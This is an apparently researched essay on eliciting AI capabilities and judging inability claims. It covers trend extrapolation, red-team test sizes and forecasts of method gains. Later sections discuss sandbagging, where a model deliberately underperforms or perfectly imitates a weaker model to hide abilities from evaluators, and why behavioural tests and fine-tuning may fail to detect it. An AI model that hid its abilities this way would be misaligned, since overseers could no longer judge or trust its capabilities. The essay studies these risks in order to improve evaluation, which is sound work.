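An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts for the best prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Even these errors were small in percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. In a more realistic test, which sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the best prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 17 percentage points.

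The forecasts for the best prompt were too low 34% of the time. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest probability that a model's reply to a real user message marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

The analysis separates several sources of error. Noise in the ranking of the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true relation is curved, the forecast may be too high or too low. The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the small sample. For example, if one prompt in 5,000 uses an especially effective trick, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such prompt about 82% of the time, while a set of 100,000 will contain about 20. A curve fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict how well the trick works. Elicitation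 has the same problem, because the best prompt may rely on an idea that none of the tested prompts contained.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In their main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60. The method is useful to a developer who wants a predictable product, but the forecast applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original.

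Several newer methods measure rare outputs instead of extrapolating to them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs far more often, and then reweights the results to match the original model's probabilities. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain answer, each occurrence of that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful output.

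Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They pause it partway through its answers, use its internal activity to judge which answers are heading towards the rare outcome, and devote more of the available computation to those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million outcome might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has been reached. These methods extend the range an evaluator can measure, so any curve has to extend less far beyond the data.

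### Forecasting gains from better methods

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an early attempt to forecast what better methods would add. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation, and one general factor alone explained nearly 80%. They then fitted S-shaped curves that predict a model's score on a harder task from these factors.

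The curves also predicted how much stronger models would gain from chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and from self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. The predictions were accurate on held-out models even when Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves only to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They registered their curves in advance so that others could test them on later models.

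This forecast uses a trend across model releases to predict how existing methods will work on new models. It could not account for new methods, which soon made its comparison between a plain prompt and one that asks for reasoning less relevant. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, so the difference between the two prompts no longer captures most of what reasoning contributes.

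Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast the method trend itself. They used the compute-equivalent gain described earlier, which expresses an improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They counted only methods that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and make the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. These two limits define the allowed effort. For each method, they estimated the gain on an imaginary average task and how well it combined with earlier methods.

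For example, they put the combined gain from two tools for searching the web and retrieving text at 9. Toolformer, which came later, had an estimated gain of 7, but it overlapped heavily with the others. They therefore raised its gain to the power 0.3 before multiplying, which gives 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. To combine five categories of methods, they ranked the gains from largest to smallest and used

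total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴), with *M* = 0.6.

The best-fitting line through Davidson and colleagues' totals rises tenfold each year. If that trend continued, a model whose weights leaked would, after two years of new methods, perform like one trained with 100 times as much compute. The researchers therefore propose a "safety buffer", in which developers restrict a model before its expected improvements make it dangerous.

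The forecast is extremely sensitive to *M*, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. Their latest category totals, from late 2023, are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With *M* = 0.6, these give a total gain of about 45,000, compared with about 3,200 at 0.4 and about 2.4 million at 0.8. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the amount of guesswork and conclude that better forecasts require experiments, especially on how well methods combine.

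Later data are compatible with a tenfold yearly gain but do not test it properly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier research had found a factor of about three for improvements in initial training alone. If that rate still held, everything else would account for a factor of roughly 5 to 20, a range that includes ten. But the estimate compares new models with old ones, so it also includes better data and training. A proper test would apply 2025 methods to a 2023 model.

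### A trend that changed twice in six months

AISI's cyber tests show how quickly a trend across model releases can fail. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates the length of task, in hours of expert work, that each new model can complete 80% of the time. Every model gets the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knows that the token limit makes these estimates too low, but using the same limit for every model keeps the scores comparable.

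In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate gives a 2.8-fold increase and the later one a 5.9-fold increase. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

A rough calculation gives some idea of how far the trend underestimated Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview seven months later. By then, a doubling time of eight months would have raised the task length to 29 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would have raised it to 45 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and no task in the set is longer than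 12 hours, so AISI could not tell where the model's reliability would begin to fall.

When AISI left any one model out of its February estimate, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range reflects only how consistent the results from existing models are, not the chance that the next models will follow a different trend.

The choice of starting date also matters. A separate Lyptus Research study, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, gives a doubling time for cyber tasks of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Both figures may describe the past accurately, but they lead to very different forecasts.

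Longer forecasts are even more sensitive to their assumptions. In January 2026, METR pointed to a forecasting model that includes a number for how much easier each doubling is than the last. Changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

AISI rightly did not present its curve as a forecast. In May 2026 it could not say whether the two new models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. The old tasks can no longer settle this, because without the token limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI has moved to harder tests such as Zero Energy, the range that both Astra models solved. AISI says Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. The Astra results confirm rapid progress, but they can't be placed on the earlier curve.

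## When extrapolation to a limit is justified

Extending a trend to an unobserved case can be good science, even though many of the trends above failed when extended. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo argued that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a vacuum. He had no vacuum to test this in, and relied on comparisons of how bodies fall through thicker and thinner media.

In mercury, gold sinks and lead floats. In water, a marble egg sinks a hundred times as fast as a hen's egg. When both fall 20 cubits through air, the marble egg lands less than four finger-breadths ahead (under 1% of the distance). Since the differences in speed shrink as the medium gets thinner, Galileo thought it "highly probable" that they would disappear in a vacuum. In the late seventeenth century, experimenters confirmed this by dropping a feather and a gold coin in a glass tube with the air pumped out,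 as Museo Galileo's *Feather and guinea experiment* describes.

The shrinking differences alone would have been a weak argument, because an inflated bladder still falls far behind a piece of lead in air. Galileo therefore looked for the cause. If lead fell faster because it is heavier, it should stay ahead by the same proportion at any distance, since the weights don't change. But by his figures, a very heavy body is ahead of a very light one by less than a tenth of the distance after one cubit, by a third after 12 cubits and by nine tenths after 100. He explained this by the resistance of the medium, which grows with speed and soon stops the light body from accelerating. Without a medium, the light body would keep accelerating.

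This reasoning was sound because Galileo knew which obstacle he was removing and had already removed most of it. He measured air to be about 400 times lighter than water (the true figure is about 800). Removing the remaining air takes away more of the same obstacle and gives the falling body no new power. Galileo got some intermediate cases wrong because his rule for speeds in different media allowed for buoyancy but left out drag. His limit was still right because both disappear when the medium is removed.

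The philosopher John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, puts the case in an equation. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures friction, a body that starts from rest has, after time *t*, the speed

*v* = (*g*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)) = *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + …

As *k* shrinks to zero, every term except *gt* disappears, leaving the speed in a vacuum. If *g* is 10 metres per second squared, the speed after one second is 9.52 metres per second when *k* is 0.1, 9.95 when *k* is 0.01, and 10 in a vacuum. Norton's other examples show that a trend doesn't always lead to the value that holds in the limiting case itself.

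### The argument for an AI model

Suppose an evaluator removes one obstacle after another and the score rises from 40% to 52%, 58% and 61%. Each gain is half the previous one, so the fitted curve levels off at 64%. To conclude that the model's ceiling is about 64%, the evaluator has to assume the following.

1. Scores do not fall as obstacles go.
2. The remaining obstacles are like those already removed.
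3. Removing an obstacle adds no ability.
4. The data reach the bend of the curve, and the fitted curve predicts scores that the evaluator held back.
5. The limit exists, does not depend on the order of removal, and describes a possible system.

The third assumption depends on telling an uncovered ability from a taught one, with scaffolds as well as with training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggests that a scaffold may increase a model's effective capacity, so that only a larger model could do the same work alone. A trend across such scaffolds would approach the limit of the model and scaffold together.

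The fourth condition is hard to meet because curves with very different limits can fit the same scores almost equally well. Galileo had an advantage here too, because for the two eggs he had to extrapolate over less than 1% of the fall, whereas a score of 61% leaves 39 points over which the curve could change unexpectedly.

### More help can lower a score

Allowing a model more effort never lowers its ceiling, but it can lower its score in a particular set-up, and the evaluator fits the curve to those scores.

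Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first contained only the question, the second also asked the model to think step by step, and the third added strict rules, such as to use no outside common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97%, in that order, so more instruction seemed to help. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.00%, 96.36% and 94.00%, so the strict rules cancelled the gain from step-by-step reasoning, a reversal Khan calls the "prompting inversion". In one problem, the rules led GPT-5 to interpret "two times older" as three times the age.

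The harm to GPT-5 is better established than the benefit to GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 31 fewer correct answers under the strict rules than with the simpler prompt, which is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-4o gained only four. Khan also used a single benchmark and asked each question once. The paper lists the newer model as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model Khan tested. If the result holds, an evaluator can't assume that a prompt trend measured on one model will continue on a stronger one.

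Scaffolds can cause the same problem. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can still do earlier tasks as their scaffold grows. The benchmark adds tools, written procedures or specialist agents in three to six stages and never removes anything, so an agent keeps everything it needed for the earlier tasks.

In the worst cases, performance on earlier tasks fell by 5.3% as the scaffold gained tools, by 4.0% as it gained procedures and by 34.7% as it gained specialist agents. These are relative losses, so a 5.3% fall would take a success rate of 30% to about 28.4%. The largest loss was on a hard set of 63 tasks, of which the agents solved about 4%, so that loss may reflect very few tasks. On another set, Ke and colleagues found that when agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved, the lead agent had often stopped calling specialists it had used successfully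 before.

The average score can rise even when agents start to fail some tasks they could solve before. On 454 tasks with business software, agents solved 30.2% with the full collection of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task required. They used nearly three times as many tokens with the full collection. A curve through the averages would show the rise but not these failures.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require facts from several documents, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts, averaged over ten runs. On GSM8K, it solved 43% of the problems with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but only 24% with all five parts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in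 the study, scores hardly differed between combinations.

Liu also reports that some smaller combination always matched or beat the full set. Luck could explain part of this, because the best of many noisy scores will often beat any particular one. The ten-run comparison is more convincing, but the agents could write only 256 tokens at each step, so plans and notes may have taken up space needed for the answer.

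*Harness Engineering* (2026) suggests, as an untested intuition, that success plotted against scaffold complexity follows a roughly concave curve. In one experiment it describes, the tools and memory of an automatically improved scaffold raised the score, but its new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points.

Adding help can also add obstacles, such as a distracting list of tools or an overly strict rule. An evaluator can keep the trend from falling by recording the best score so far instead of the latest one, but lucky scores then push the curve up.

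### Obstacles of a new kind

Before late 2024, evaluators mostly looked for hidden ability with better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and sometimes with light fine-tuning. Then developers began to release reasoning models. Step-by-step prompts had already shown that written reasoning helps, but no trend in prompts or scaffolds had shown how much more a model would gain from training to reason well.

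The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests what such a trend would miss. An evaluator who tried only prompts might have found the third of the gain that came from the opening word "Alright" and concluded that there was little left to find. Much of the full gain seems to come from ability the model already had, so reinforcement learning also removed an obstacle that no prompt had removed.

The comparison with Galileo is weakest here because he knew that air was a medium like water, only thinner. An evaluator can list the obstacles they have found but can't show that the undiscovered ones are similar. They can avoid this problem by limiting the allowed effort to named methods, such as today's prompts and scaffolds. The estimate may then be sound, but it is a poor guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights two years from now.

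Aaron Scher argues that nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do with reasonable elicitation. Scher considers the claim that these models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team spent four years on it with a tenth of the compute used in the original training. Scher expects most people who worry about AI risk to reject this claim, but sees no way to prove it false. A serious test would have to include prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning, direct changes to a model's internal activity and new methods. A larger token budget would cover only a small part of that.

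According to Scher, the last models whose abilities researchers fully elicited were probably Google's 2018 BERT language models, because thousands of researchers spent years adapting them to different tasks. No recent model has received nearly as much attention, since developers soon move on to the next one. Scher compares this with the computer industry, which turned to chips with several processing cores only after an easier way of making chips faster stopped working.

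This is a good argument that nobody has measured the hidden ability, but it is not evidence that much ability is hidden. One critic replied that a determined effort to extrapolate trends, together with less direct evidence, could give a fairly good idea of whether a claim like Scher's is true.

### The dispute over hidden reserves

Researchers have argued online about how large these reserves are. Those who think the reserves are large point out that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release. They expect that in three years people will get much more out of today's models. If they are right, a model could already be past a danger threshold even though its test scores place it safely below.

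The main reply is that scaffold work has added little compared with developers' own training. METR's best scaffold raised GPT-4's score by about eight points, while OpenAI's further training had raised it by about 25. On this view, METR would have gained more by waiting six months for developers to improve their training.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives figures that partly support the reply. Within one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the share of software faults solved from 49.0% to 73.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, the share ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, nearly as large a difference. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, it ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that may be a difference between the two models. But the gap may not always shrink. In Starace's results, Opus 4.7 gained more from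 a better scaffold on harder questions than weaker Claude models did.

*ReCreate* (2026) presents evidence for larger reserves. It compares five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 software faults. The best scaffold solved 147 faults, and the five combined solved 184. *ReCreate* treats the other 37 as faults that a better scaffold could fix. But the five scaffolds combined also had five attempts at each fault, so luck may explain some of the 37.

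*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that agents with scaffolds built for a particular kind of task still had an advantage over general-purpose ones, though a capable enough model might work out useful procedures for itself and gain little from a specialised scaffold.

The reply about training is persuasive about scaffolds, but it does not show that the total reserve of hidden ability is small. Developers' training counts as elicitation when it brings out ability that was already there. If some of GPT-4's 25 extra points came from ability that OpenAI's training uncovered rather than created, the base model already had that ability in reserve. Even some people who doubt that much reserve remains accept that reasoning models revealed a reserve that better training could reach.

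Some of them add that reinforcement learning has since brought out most of what models can do on the kinds of tasks developers train for. An evaluator could then use performance on those tasks as a rough, cautious guide to what the model might do on messier ones. This fits the evidence fairly well. Developers train their models heavily for coding, and METR found that two commercial coding products did no better than its own scaffolds. But on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Schema more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, although it also supplied a method. Models probably have little hidden ability on tasks that resemble their training, but may have a great deal on other tasks.

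Retesting old models with newer methods would help settle the dispute. If three of ten retested models beat their original estimated ceilings, evaluators should warn that the next model has about a 30% chance of beating its own. With only ten cases, the true chance could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* also favours probabilities, and considers strict guarantees against future elicitation methods unachievable.

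### When the order changes the limit

A trend can lead to different limits depending on which quantity is taken to its limit first. Suppose two bodies fall according to Norton's equation, and one has twice the friction coefficient of the other. At any fixed time, their speeds get closer to equal as the medium gets thinner. But in any given medium, however thin, each body eventually settles at a speed of *g*/*k*, so the one with less friction ends up moving twice as fast.

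GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 follow a similar pattern. Extrapolating them as reasoning effort increases gives a much lower limit if the evaluator has not restored the memory first.

When each change is a fixed part that an evaluator can switch on or off, the order in which they add the parts doesn't affect the finished set-up. The order does matter if the evaluator adapts each change to the previous ones or discards any change that doesn't immediately help.

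In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) had software repeatedly rewrite an agent's scaffold in response to the agent's successes and failures. The model, a version of DeepSeek V4, kept the same weights throughout. On 50 program-repair tasks, one rewriting method raised the score from 82% to 94%. After five more rounds of rewriting, this time for tasks that involved adding features to software, the score on the repair tasks had fallen to 32%.

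Across all their experiments, Zhao and colleagues traced 87% of the newly failed tasks to checks or reminders that suited only the newer kind of task. For example, a scaffold rewritten for a benchmark about writing tests may block a submission that repairs the program instead. An evaluator could get back to the 94% by restoring the old scaffold, so the ceiling has not changed. But extrapolating from the successive scores would give a different limit if the tasks came in a different order.

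Discarding changes too early is also a risk, though Liu's evidence for it is weaker. In one run of 100 questions, reflection lowered the small Llama model's score by 0.072 when the agent had only tools, but raised it by 0.054 when the agent also had structured reasoning. An evaluator who tried reflection with tools alone would have rejected it. But over ten runs, the gain shrank to 0.005. Liu also found that adding up the parts' separate effects predicted new combinations better than a formula that included interactions between pairs.

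### When the limit describes the wrong system

A person who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right. If someone checks each guess and allows another, the chance of at least one correct answer after *k* independent guesses is 1 − 0.75^*k*, which is 94% after ten guesses and approaches 100%. The score never falls as guesses are added, each guess is made the same way, the guesser learns nothing from earlier guesses, and the formula predicts held-out results perfectly. But the limit doesn't show that the guesser knows anything about the subject, because all the knowledge comes from the checker.

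Norton gives a geometric example of a trend that leads to the wrong value. Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction produces an ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball. When its half-length *a* is large, its surface area is close to π²*a* and its volume is 4π*a*/3, so the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36, as the ellipsoid gets longer. The shape itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is 2.

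The two values differ because a long ellipsoid still tapers over much of its length, and thin parts have more surface for their volume. As the ellipsoid lengthens, any fixed stretch near the middle becomes more like a cylinder, but the tapering never becomes a negligible share of the whole. If the sphere is instead lengthened into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, the ends become negligible and the ratio tends to 2, the value for an infinite cylinder.

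An agent could behave like the ellipsoid if it knows its token budget, works until it has used 95% of it and then submits its answer. Its score might rise towards 90% as the budget grows, but with no budget limit it would never submit anything and would score zero. The 90% figure therefore describes the agent well when its budget is very large, but is completely wrong when the budget is unlimited.

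Sometimes no system can exist at the limit. As a sphere grows, its ratio of surface area to volume tends to zero, but Norton points out that an infinitely large sphere cannot exist, because none of its points would be at a finite distance from the centre. A model with no obstacles at all may also be impossible, because every run needs a prompt, a way of choosing tokens and a rule for stopping, and any of these can lower the score. An evaluator should therefore estimate the score for a specific set-up at the end of the trend, such as a named scaffold with 100 million tokens per task.

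Following a trend to its limit can also lead to a system in which the model does almost nothing. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recommends reporting results for a series of increasingly helpful scaffolds, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. An open task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a heavily scaffolded one tests whether it can carry out and adapt a method it was given. If the script does all the work, even a perfect score is no longer evidence about the model.

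### Four kinds of extrapolation

The table applies the five assumptions to four trends that an evaluator might extend.

| What increases | Scores do not fall | Remaining obstacles are similar | No ability added | Data can test the curve | Limit is meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Yes, if any correct answer counts | Not always, as memory or a stopping rule may become the obstacle | Yes, with a fixed scaffold | Yes, up to the largest affordable budget | Only for a stated, finite budget |
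| Repeated attempts | Yes | Yes, if attempts are independent | Yes, unless the checker supplies the answer | Yes, often up to thousands of attempts | Only if a user could recognise a success |
| Amount of fine-tuning | Usually, but overfitting can lower them | Unclear | Often not | Yes, on new tasks | Yes, for the model after training |
| Invention of new methods | Not always | No | Often not | Hardly, as few people retest old models | No, as invention has no known end point |

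Repeated attempts come closest to Galileo's case, because each attempt is the same as the last and the mathematics is well understood. An evaluator can reasonably use 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, although the usual formulas don't help find a ceiling below 100%. Extending a token curve from 10 million to 30 million tokens is also reasonable if the failed runs were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. It is much riskier if they stopped early or had lost earlier information.

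With fine-tuning, a good fit on new tasks supports an estimate for the fine-tuned model, which may know things the original did not. Forecasting new methods mostly means predicting what people will invent. If they find a way past an obstacle nobody has recognised, an estimate based on existing methods will be too low.

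## From an estimated ceiling to the claim that a model cannot do something

A developer that estimates a model's ceiling usually wants to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Answering "no" is an inability claim, which means the model can't do it even with further elicitation. This is much harder to support than a claim of ability, which needs only one working procedure, because it has to cover every permitted procedure, including those nobody has tried.

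Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability but a failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do. In early tests on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

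Even a lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on similar questions, but we can't infer from that score how well it would carry out a real attack.

Barnett and Thiergart go a little too far when they say that failures provide no strong evidence of inability. A failure is good evidence if the evaluator's methods would probably have succeeded on a model that had the ability, but it is hard to find out how probable that is.

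### What a run of failures shows

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail, equal to 5% gives the highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

After 300 independent failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the prompt, scaffold, budget and mix of tasks used in those attempts. The model could succeed more often with another scaffold, as GPT-4 Turbo's results show.

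A persistent attacker could also succeed despite a 1% limit. If the true rate is just under 1%, someone who makes another 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 failures, and no successes, for every attempt the attacker might make. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means about 5,800 failures.

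Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same formula to work out which claims a test can support when the model produces no harmful output. The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts.

| True rate of harmful outputs | Prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% | Chance of a clean result with 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
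| 1% | 299 | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 81.1% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 97.9% |

Current suites can therefore detect common harms but not rare ones. Most models that cause harm at a rate of 0.01% would pass even the largest suite.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind about two possible rates, *p* and half of *p*. The lower rate makes a clean result more likely by a factor of

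[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]^*n*.

With 520 prompts, this factor is about 14 when *p* is 1% but only 1.3 when *p* is 0.1%. Kaur concludes that for common harms a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. This is correct for comparing rates, but it offers little support for the claim that a model cannot do something. Even if the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, the model still succeeds once in 200 attempts. Kaur agrees that one reproducible success counts for far more than any number of failures when judging ability.

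The number of attempts can also overstate the evidence. Many test prompts are variations on the same template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. If 300 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide only as much information as about 88 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to roughly 3%. Similarly, a hundred prompts from an expert who adjusts each one in response to the last count as a single trial.

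To judge how much evidence a failed campaign provides, the evaluator needs to try the same methods on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, turning even odds into a 90% chance. Kaur calculates that if the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05% for a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

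Kaur multiplies these factors when a campaign is repeated, so five failures of the better campaign would change the odds by a factor of about 59,000. That factor is much too large if the campaign fails for a reason specific to the model. Suppose a method uncovers an ability in 80% of the models that have it and always fails on the other 20%. From even odds, one failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 17%, and a hundred more failures leave it there. Only a different method could lower it further. Models with planted abilities can serve as positive controls for estimating the 80%, but the estimate will be too high if real concealment is harder to undo.

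### A model that can imitate a weaker one

Some of an evaluator's methods may share a weakness that no positive control reveals. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that this is unavoidable when a model conceals its ability perfectly and the evaluator looks only at its behaviour.

The proof describes the model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. An agent that can't tell two inputs apart has to respond to both in the same way. Mahran's theorem shows that a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like an agent that draws only the evaluator's distinctions, by ignoring any others. A model that misses a distinction can't imitate an agent that responds to it.

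Mahran illustrates this with 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answer gives a model one of these solutions and asks for one that looks the same to the judge.

A careful model reads both the reasoning and the answer, while a superficial model reads only the answer. If both always return a valid solution with the right final answer, they pass all 20 tests with identical replies, and the judge can't tell that the careful model would also recognise flawed reasoning. By contrast, a model that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply whether the answer is 8 or 3, so it must fail on one of them.

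A better judge only partly solves the problem. If the judge also reads the reasoning, the careful model can now show that it recognises flaws. But if it keeps imitating the superficial model, both will fail on the same ten flawed solutions. The judge will see that the careful model fails, but not whether it is unable or unwilling to do better. More generally, Mahran shows that no behavioural test, however good the evaluator, can distinguish a perfect imitation from what it imitates. An inability claim based on behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

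The theorem makes strong assumptions. The model has no memory from one question to the next, its reply depends only on what it perceives in the input (including any random seed), and it knows how the weaker agent would behave. The most important assumption is that the model can use any rule for turning what it perceives into a reply, even one that a real model could not compute.

For language models, the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on this last assumption. Mahran counts any system that can copy its prompt as able to distinguish every prompt, so an ordinary language model meets the theorem's main condition almost automatically. The theorem doesn't address whether the model could imitate a weaker model without error across thousands of prompts and many tools, how likely it is to try, or how often an imperfect imitation would be detected.

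The result also applies only while the model stays the same. Fine-tuning the model or adding noise to its weights changes it, so either may reveal an ability that no prompt could. Evidence the model can't control may also help. Mahran's examples are a system log that the model can't write to and measurements of its internal activity, to the extent that the model can't shape them. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't provide such evidence, because the model writes the explanation too.

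### What people could extract and what the model might do

Whether concealment matters depends on whether the inability claim is about the people using the model or the model itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) distinguishes the most that people could get a model to do from the most that it might do in deployment, where its inputs could bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

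To bound what people could extract from the model, the developer has a red team (testers who act as attackers) try to misuse it. The claim then depends on whether the red team is at least as capable as the real attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and both groups can read the same published research. A perfectly concealed ability matters less here, because an attacker with the same access would have trouble finding it too.

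The bound holds only until methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the test. It also has to keep the weights secure, since it can't withdraw a stolen model after a later test reveals a danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept this approach in principle, because evaluators have access that attackers lack, both to fine-tuning and to versions without safety training. But they doubt that evaluators could match a government, and they think current tests very probably miss important forms of attack.

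A skilled red team isn't enough to bound the model's own behaviour, because the model may use abilities in deployment that it withholds from every tester. Redwood Research describes two arguments that a developer could make.

One argument relies on prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. The developer must list the ways the model might underperform, such as reluctance to do harm or a habit of imitating ordinary human answers, and then argue that the helpful-only training has removed most of them. This is plausible for a general reluctance to do harm, because the training can include some harmful tasks, but much less plausible for a model that sandbags only on the few tests that matter most. The developer must also argue, therefore, that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely.

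Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, which would have made it easy to rule out. That argument is no longer safe, since GPT-6 Astra can underperform when told to and OpenAI doubted that it could reliably catch a covert attempt. A developer can still look for scores below the usual trend or failures on unusually easy questions, but this requires knowing what scores to expect from a model that isn't sandbagging.

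The other argument relies on fine-tuning the model on tasks similar to the dangerous one. It supports an upper bound if the developer can defend all of these claims:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises the underperformance, through a higher loss or a lower reward.
3. When training penalises underperformance, it removes it, on the test tasks as well.

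The claim about similar behaviour can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so training never penalised the sandbagging. A model might also recognise that a human wrote the demonstrations and imitate them faithfully, but sandbag when it generates its own text.

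Training can penalise underperformance only if the demonstrations or grades are good enough. If the model could do better than its human demonstrators, imitating them perfectly still hides part of its ability. This can happen even when the model is generally weaker than people, because its best strategy may differ from theirs. Redwood Research mentions agents that checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did on the same research tasks.

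Redwood Research thinks that sandbagging that training penalises will usually be easy to remove, since "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson. But a handful of demonstrations may be too few to teach it, and very rare sandbagging may hardly affect the loss. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying its best strategies, so training would never reward them. Developers can use planted-ability tests to check how often training succeeds, though planted sandbagging may differ from natural sandbagging.

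If fine-tuning teaches the model a new skill, its score will be too high. This is less of a problem for showing that a model cannot do something than for estimating its ceiling, because the error is on the safe side. If a developer tries to prevent it by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, the first claim becomes weaker, because the model has more opportunity to behave differently on the two sets.

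### Calculating a safety margin

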